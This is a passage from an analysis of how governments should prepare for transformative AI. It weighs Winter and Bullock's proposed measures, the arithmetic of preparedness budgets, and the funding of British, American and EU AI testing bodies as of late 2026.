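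A lead time of about three years is a reason to start early, but AI may still arrive before the project is finished. The chance of that is about 13% at Ord's rates and 75% at the rate of 46% a year implied by the AI Futures Project's forecast.

Winter and Bullock reject two other approaches. They think that if governments leave AI to the market, a crisis will eventually force officials to write rules in a hurry, without the staff or information to write them well. If governments regulate strictly now, they have to predict the technology, which they have usually done badly. In 1992, for example, the United States passed a law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. People who want much stricter rules may not find this persuasive, since one bad prediction doesn't show that all early rules fail. Winter and Bullock respond that the measures they list are the ones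 with a realistic chance of passing soon.

### The measures on the list

| Measure | How it would work | Main cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Developers give a government agency their safety test results and security details | The agency must keep the information secure |
| Publication duties | Developers publish their safety policies so that outsiders can check them | Publishing too much could expose trade secrets |
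| Whistleblower protection | Employees can report a serious danger even if their company has broken no law | Some frivolous lawsuits |
| Testing bodies | Government and independent experts examine new models | Needs expert staff and access to the models |
| Security standards | Companies follow voluntary rules against theft, which governments can make a condition of contracts | Companies have to meet the standards |
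| Hiring | Agencies pay more, recruit faster and keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies | Private companies pay far more |
| Flexible definitions | An agency, not the legislature, decides which models the rules cover | Less democratic control |

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, shows why the definitions matter. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base version had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, updating the threshold would have required a new law, whereas an agency could have changed its own definition much faster.

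Security standards are on the list because the theft of a model takes away some of a government's options. A developer can delay the release of a new model that turns out to be dangerous, but the delay achieves little if a foreign government already has a copy.

Most of these measures cost taxpayers very little. A reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government an email every few months. The companies didn't object to the basic idea. More money wouldn't have saved the rule, which failed because it depended on an executive order that President Trump revoked, and some conservatives had disputed its legal basis.

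### Whether the budget should have a limit

Winter and Bullock think that governments should set almost no limit on the money, effort or political capital they put into preparing for transformative AI. They reason that even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, the 5% chance of improving the outcome of such an important event would justify it a thousand times over.

That calculation is incomplete because Winter and Bullock give the chance of a benefit but not its size. For a 5% chance of success to give an expected return of a thousand times the cost, success must be worth 20,000 times the cost. For a $100 million testing program, that is $2 trillion, less than 2% of annual world output, which is believable if the program might prevent a disaster. For a $100 billion program, success would have to be worth $2,000 trillion, nearly twenty years of world output.

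Spending also has diminishing returns. Suppose a testing institute costs £100 million a year, and its results grow with its budget as they did for the ministry's fund, so that doubling the budget produces 1.23 times the results. The government should keep adding money until the last pound brings only one pound of benefit. The table shows where that happens.

| Value of what the first £100 million achieves | Best yearly budget |
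|---|---|
| 3 times its cost | £86 million |
| 20 times its cost | £1.3 billion |
| 1,000 times its cost | £350 billion |

The largest budget is about a quarter of everything the UK government spends, and the smallest is slightly less than the institute already has. Nobody has measured which row is right, so the argument for unlimited spending depends almost entirely on the claim that the benefits exceed the costs a thousand times over.

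A shortage of qualified people would probably be the first limit on how much a government could usefully spend. Winter and Bullock call recruitment the most important part of building capacity, and they say that private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) mentions that Meta has offered leading AI researchers packages worth more than a billion dollars. A government that tripled its hiring budget overnight would spend much of the money to pay the same people more. Some of its recruits would come from independent testing groups and AI companies' safety teams, where they were already doing similar work.

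Computing power is easier to buy than skilled staff. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute warned in July that cheap tests can make a model's cyber abilities look weaker than they are, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Extra money could therefore still help an institute that has good staff but too little computing power.

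The 5% argument also applies to every other catastrophe. A stockpile or a vaccine factory can easily have a 5% chance of greatly reducing deaths in the next severe pandemic, and ASPR already expects to fall $33.5 billion short of its needs over five years. A government that accepted the argument for both AI and pandemics would have to spend an almost unlimited sum on each, and would have no way to decide which should get the next billion.

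Winter and Bullock see this problem in other people's similar arguments. Some scholars argue that even a tiny chance of an "infinite" loss, such as human extinction, justifies strict precautions. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits of AI might also be infinite, and that AI might prevent a catastrophe. They think their proposal is different because it barely slows innovation and costs only public money. But public money can also save lives in other ways, such as preparing for pandemics, and estimates of how often pandemics happen are much better than any estimates for AI.

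### Objections to giving governments more tools

Critics worry that an agency with new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock can't rule this out, but they point out that nothing on their list lets an agency ban a model or license its developer, and they expect elected politicians to supervise the agencies. Bullock adds that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies may welcome a competent regulator.

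Another objection is that flexibility can weaken democracy. Agencies can update rules faster than a legislature can, but some fast procedures skip public comment. Winter and Bullock answer that an unprepared government is more likely to respond to an emergency with something much less democratic, such as a secret state project to build advanced AI. This seems right if the emergency comes, but if it doesn't, the public has given up some control without any benefit.

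The objection they take most seriously is that a government could use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish its opponents, so they leave wider emergency powers off their list and suggest that officials be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They also cite a dispute in which, as they see it, the US Department of War misused emergency powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

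Recent events have weakened Winter and Bullock's answer about supervision. The US government's AI testing center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but in November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked the center's officials to report to it informally. Winter and Bullock count White House oversight as a protection against overzealous regulators, but it offers no protection if the White House itself wants to misuse the agency. Publishing the center's findings would make misuse easier to notice, though the center has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

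Winter and Bullock say less about the opposite danger, that a government builds the capacity and then doesn't act on what it learns. In May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that the AI Security Institute's tests had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should reconsider its voluntary approach to testing, according to Westminster Brief. Under a voluntary system, the institute can examine a model, but the developer decides what to do about the results.

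A 50% chance that politicians would never let the ministry use the finished capability raises the break-even rate from 0.9% to 2.1% a year, the same increase as if the capability worked only half as well.

### Preparations that pay on any date

Sarma and colleagues, whose review of AI forecasts also appeared in April 2026, start from much the same uncertainty. They accept that preparing too little could be disastrous, but warn that this reasoning can justify almost any level of spending. The harm from too much caution is also easy to overlook, because nobody can count the research it prevents.

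They recommend starting with investments that are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a method nobody expects. For governments, these are technical experts, the ability to test models, ways of tracking progress, and channels for working with other countries. Winter and Bullock list most of these too.

Other policies need different timing. Security measures should take effect as soon as a model is found to have a dangerous ability, because it can be dangerous even if no one sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait until the effects on jobs are visible. But the systems that deliver that help, such as retraining programs and better unemployment insurance, take years to legislate, so work on them has to start earlier.

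Sarma and colleagues also suggest signs that should make governments revise their plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research, but they don't want these signs to trigger automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy much. Experts dispute what a milestone means even as AI passes it, so milestones are poorer triggers than sea level at a tide gauge.

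Sarma and colleagues warn that some preparations may come too late. Some leaders of AI companies have predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and if they are right, many new institutions won't be ready. The paper therefore advises governments to begin immediately and to favor what they can finish quickly. The probabilities support this advice. At the AI Futures Project's implied rate, a reporting rule that takes six months has a 79% chance of being ready in time, and a testing body that takes three years has a 25% chance. At Ord's rates, the chances are 98% and 87%. Starting with the quick measures helps a lot if AI comes early, with little downside if it comes late.

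In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a government that waits for certainty about very rapid AI progress will get it too late to prepare. They also doubt that people can leave all the difficult problems for advanced AI to solve, because some opportunities, such as the chance to stop a small group from seizing power, may disappear before that AI is available.

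The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more sceptical. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people stay in control of AI. They also think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, which would rule out Winter and Bullock's 5% as a reason to spend. They would rather make society more resilient to many kinds of harm, for example by helping defenders use AI to find weaknesses in software.

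Narayanan and Kapoor support whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting because these provide evidence whichever view of AI is correct. Many people who fear that transformative AI will arrive early want to keep powerful models in few hands, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes society fragile. If safety depends on nobody else having a model, a single leak can end it. A finance minister can therefore pay for reporting and testing without deciding who is right about the date, but restricting access to models requires choosing a side.

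### What governments have in late 2026

Britain has the largest testing body, the AI Security Institute. The government's 2025 spending review gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That is £60 million to £80 million a year over the review's three or four years. HM Treasury announced more in October in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The table lists the main sums, including a research fund described in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

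| Purpose | Sum |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, 2025 spending review | £240 million |
| AI Security Institute, extra money in October 2026 | £120 million |
| AI biosecurity, including a new laboratory | £165 million |
| AI tools and a new center for cyber defence | £130 million |
| Research on keeping AI under control, through a group of funders | up to £27 million |

Of the biosecurity sum, £65 million is for monitoring diseases and developing medical products, which could also help in a natural pandemic. The laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in free use of AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This lets it do more with its public funding, but also makes it depend on companies whose products the government is supposed to scrutinise.

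A minister told the House of Lords in June that the government was investing £1.6 billion in Britain's own AI industry, including £1.1 billion for hardware, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This rival use of the money is more than four times the institute's £360 million. The investment may strengthen the economy and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, but it isn't preparedness spending.

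The American testing center is far smaller. Congress set aside at least $55 million for AI work at NIST in 2026, including up to $10 million for the center, according to Federal Budget IQ. The center began as the AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no permanent leader.

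The President's budget for 2027 would raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to NIST. The same budget would cut NIST's laboratory programs by about 14%, from $844 million to $729 million. If AI needs good measurement science, the center might lose more from the laboratory cuts than it would gain from its own increase.

Congress hasn't written the center into law, so the next administration could more easily rename, redirect or close it. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would give the center that legal basis and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By September wider AI legislation had stalled, and some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

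The European Union passed its AI Act before it had hired much of the staff to carry it out. The Commission planned for more than 140 people when it set up its AI Office in 2024. Under the Act's code of practice, developers of the most capable models write a detailed safety framework and a report on each model, and in some cases send them to the office. Winter and Bullock say the EU struggles to fill its AI posts, partly because of slow hiring and political pressure to balance the nationalities of its staff. Germany has contributed through cooperation, including a joint statement with Britain in June on the safety and security of advanced AI, which AISI published. Cooperation lets governments share scarce experts, although a joint statement alone doesn't increase their number.

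Several American states now have the kind of disclosure laws that Winter and Bullock recommend. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar law in Illinois takes effect in 2027.

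These laws may be temporary. In June, a bipartisan group in the House proposed a framework that would write existing federal programs into law and let the federal government override state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Winter and Bullock accept that federal rules should eventually replace the states' rules, but only once the federal government has decided on its own. Otherwise the country could lose the information it already gets and receive nothing in return.

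### Plans without a rehearsal

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, where AI could improve itself without human direction. The AI Security Institute had told him in a letter that it considered this prospect much closer than it had been a few months earlier. It added that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would work for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

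*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the government's response. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He wants other countries to agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers must report risks and incidents, and that independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. He also ordered a review of every department's defences after a cyberattack on the pensions department in which the attackers apparently used AI tools. The planned cyber security law would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

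The announcement includes no emergency plan for a loss of control over AI and no national exercise. Britain rehearsed for a pandemic with every government department in 2025, and the United States rehearsed for a series of extreme solar storms in 2024. Both exercises revealed confusion about who should decide what, or what a warning meant, and officials will probably face the same confusion in an AI emergency. DSIT, which runs the AI Security Institute, lists a lack of tested plans for major incidents among the main risks across all its work, not only AI.

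An exercise would also take much less time than an international agreement. Burnham hopes to secure a deal among the G20 countries while Britain leads the group in 2027, but he accepts that the world can't wait for the leaders' summit that November. The chance that transformative AI will arrive before the summit is more than one in three at the AI Futures Project's implied rate, and about 4% at Ord's rates.

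### How the sums compare

Most comparisons between these budgets and those for other dangers are misleading. Congress approved about $3 billion in 2026 for four American pandemic programs, nearly 300 times the testing center's $11 million. But most of the pandemic money goes to developing and buying vaccines, drugs and equipment, while the center produces information. ASPR's estimate of $66.9 billion is what its agencies think they need, so it isn't comparable to money a government has approved for AI.

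NOAA's next pair of space weather satellites is a closer comparison for the center, because both exist to detect danger. The satellites cost roughly $140 million a year, about thirteen times the center's current budget and five times the proposed one. In Britain, the institute's £360 million is about a third of the £1 billion the government is putting into health protection during the current spending review period, if the extra £120 million covers the same years.

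The ministry's rule for upkeep helps show how much a government should spend, which none of these ratios does. Under that rule, a yearly cost is worth paying if it is less than the arrival rate multiplied by the loss that the capability averts. At Ord's rate of about 4.5% a year, $28 million for the American center is worth paying if its work would reduce the harm from transformative AI by at least about $620 million. At the 1.4% from Laplace's rule, the reduction would have to be at least about $2 billion. Even at 1 in 6,000 a year, the minimum is about $170 billion, less than 0.2% of the world's yearly output.

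Anyone who expects AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution could therefore support a budget of this size at any of these rates, without relying on Winter and Bullock's argument for almost unlimited spending. The same person could still doubt that a center with no permanent leader and no published research would reduce the harm at all.
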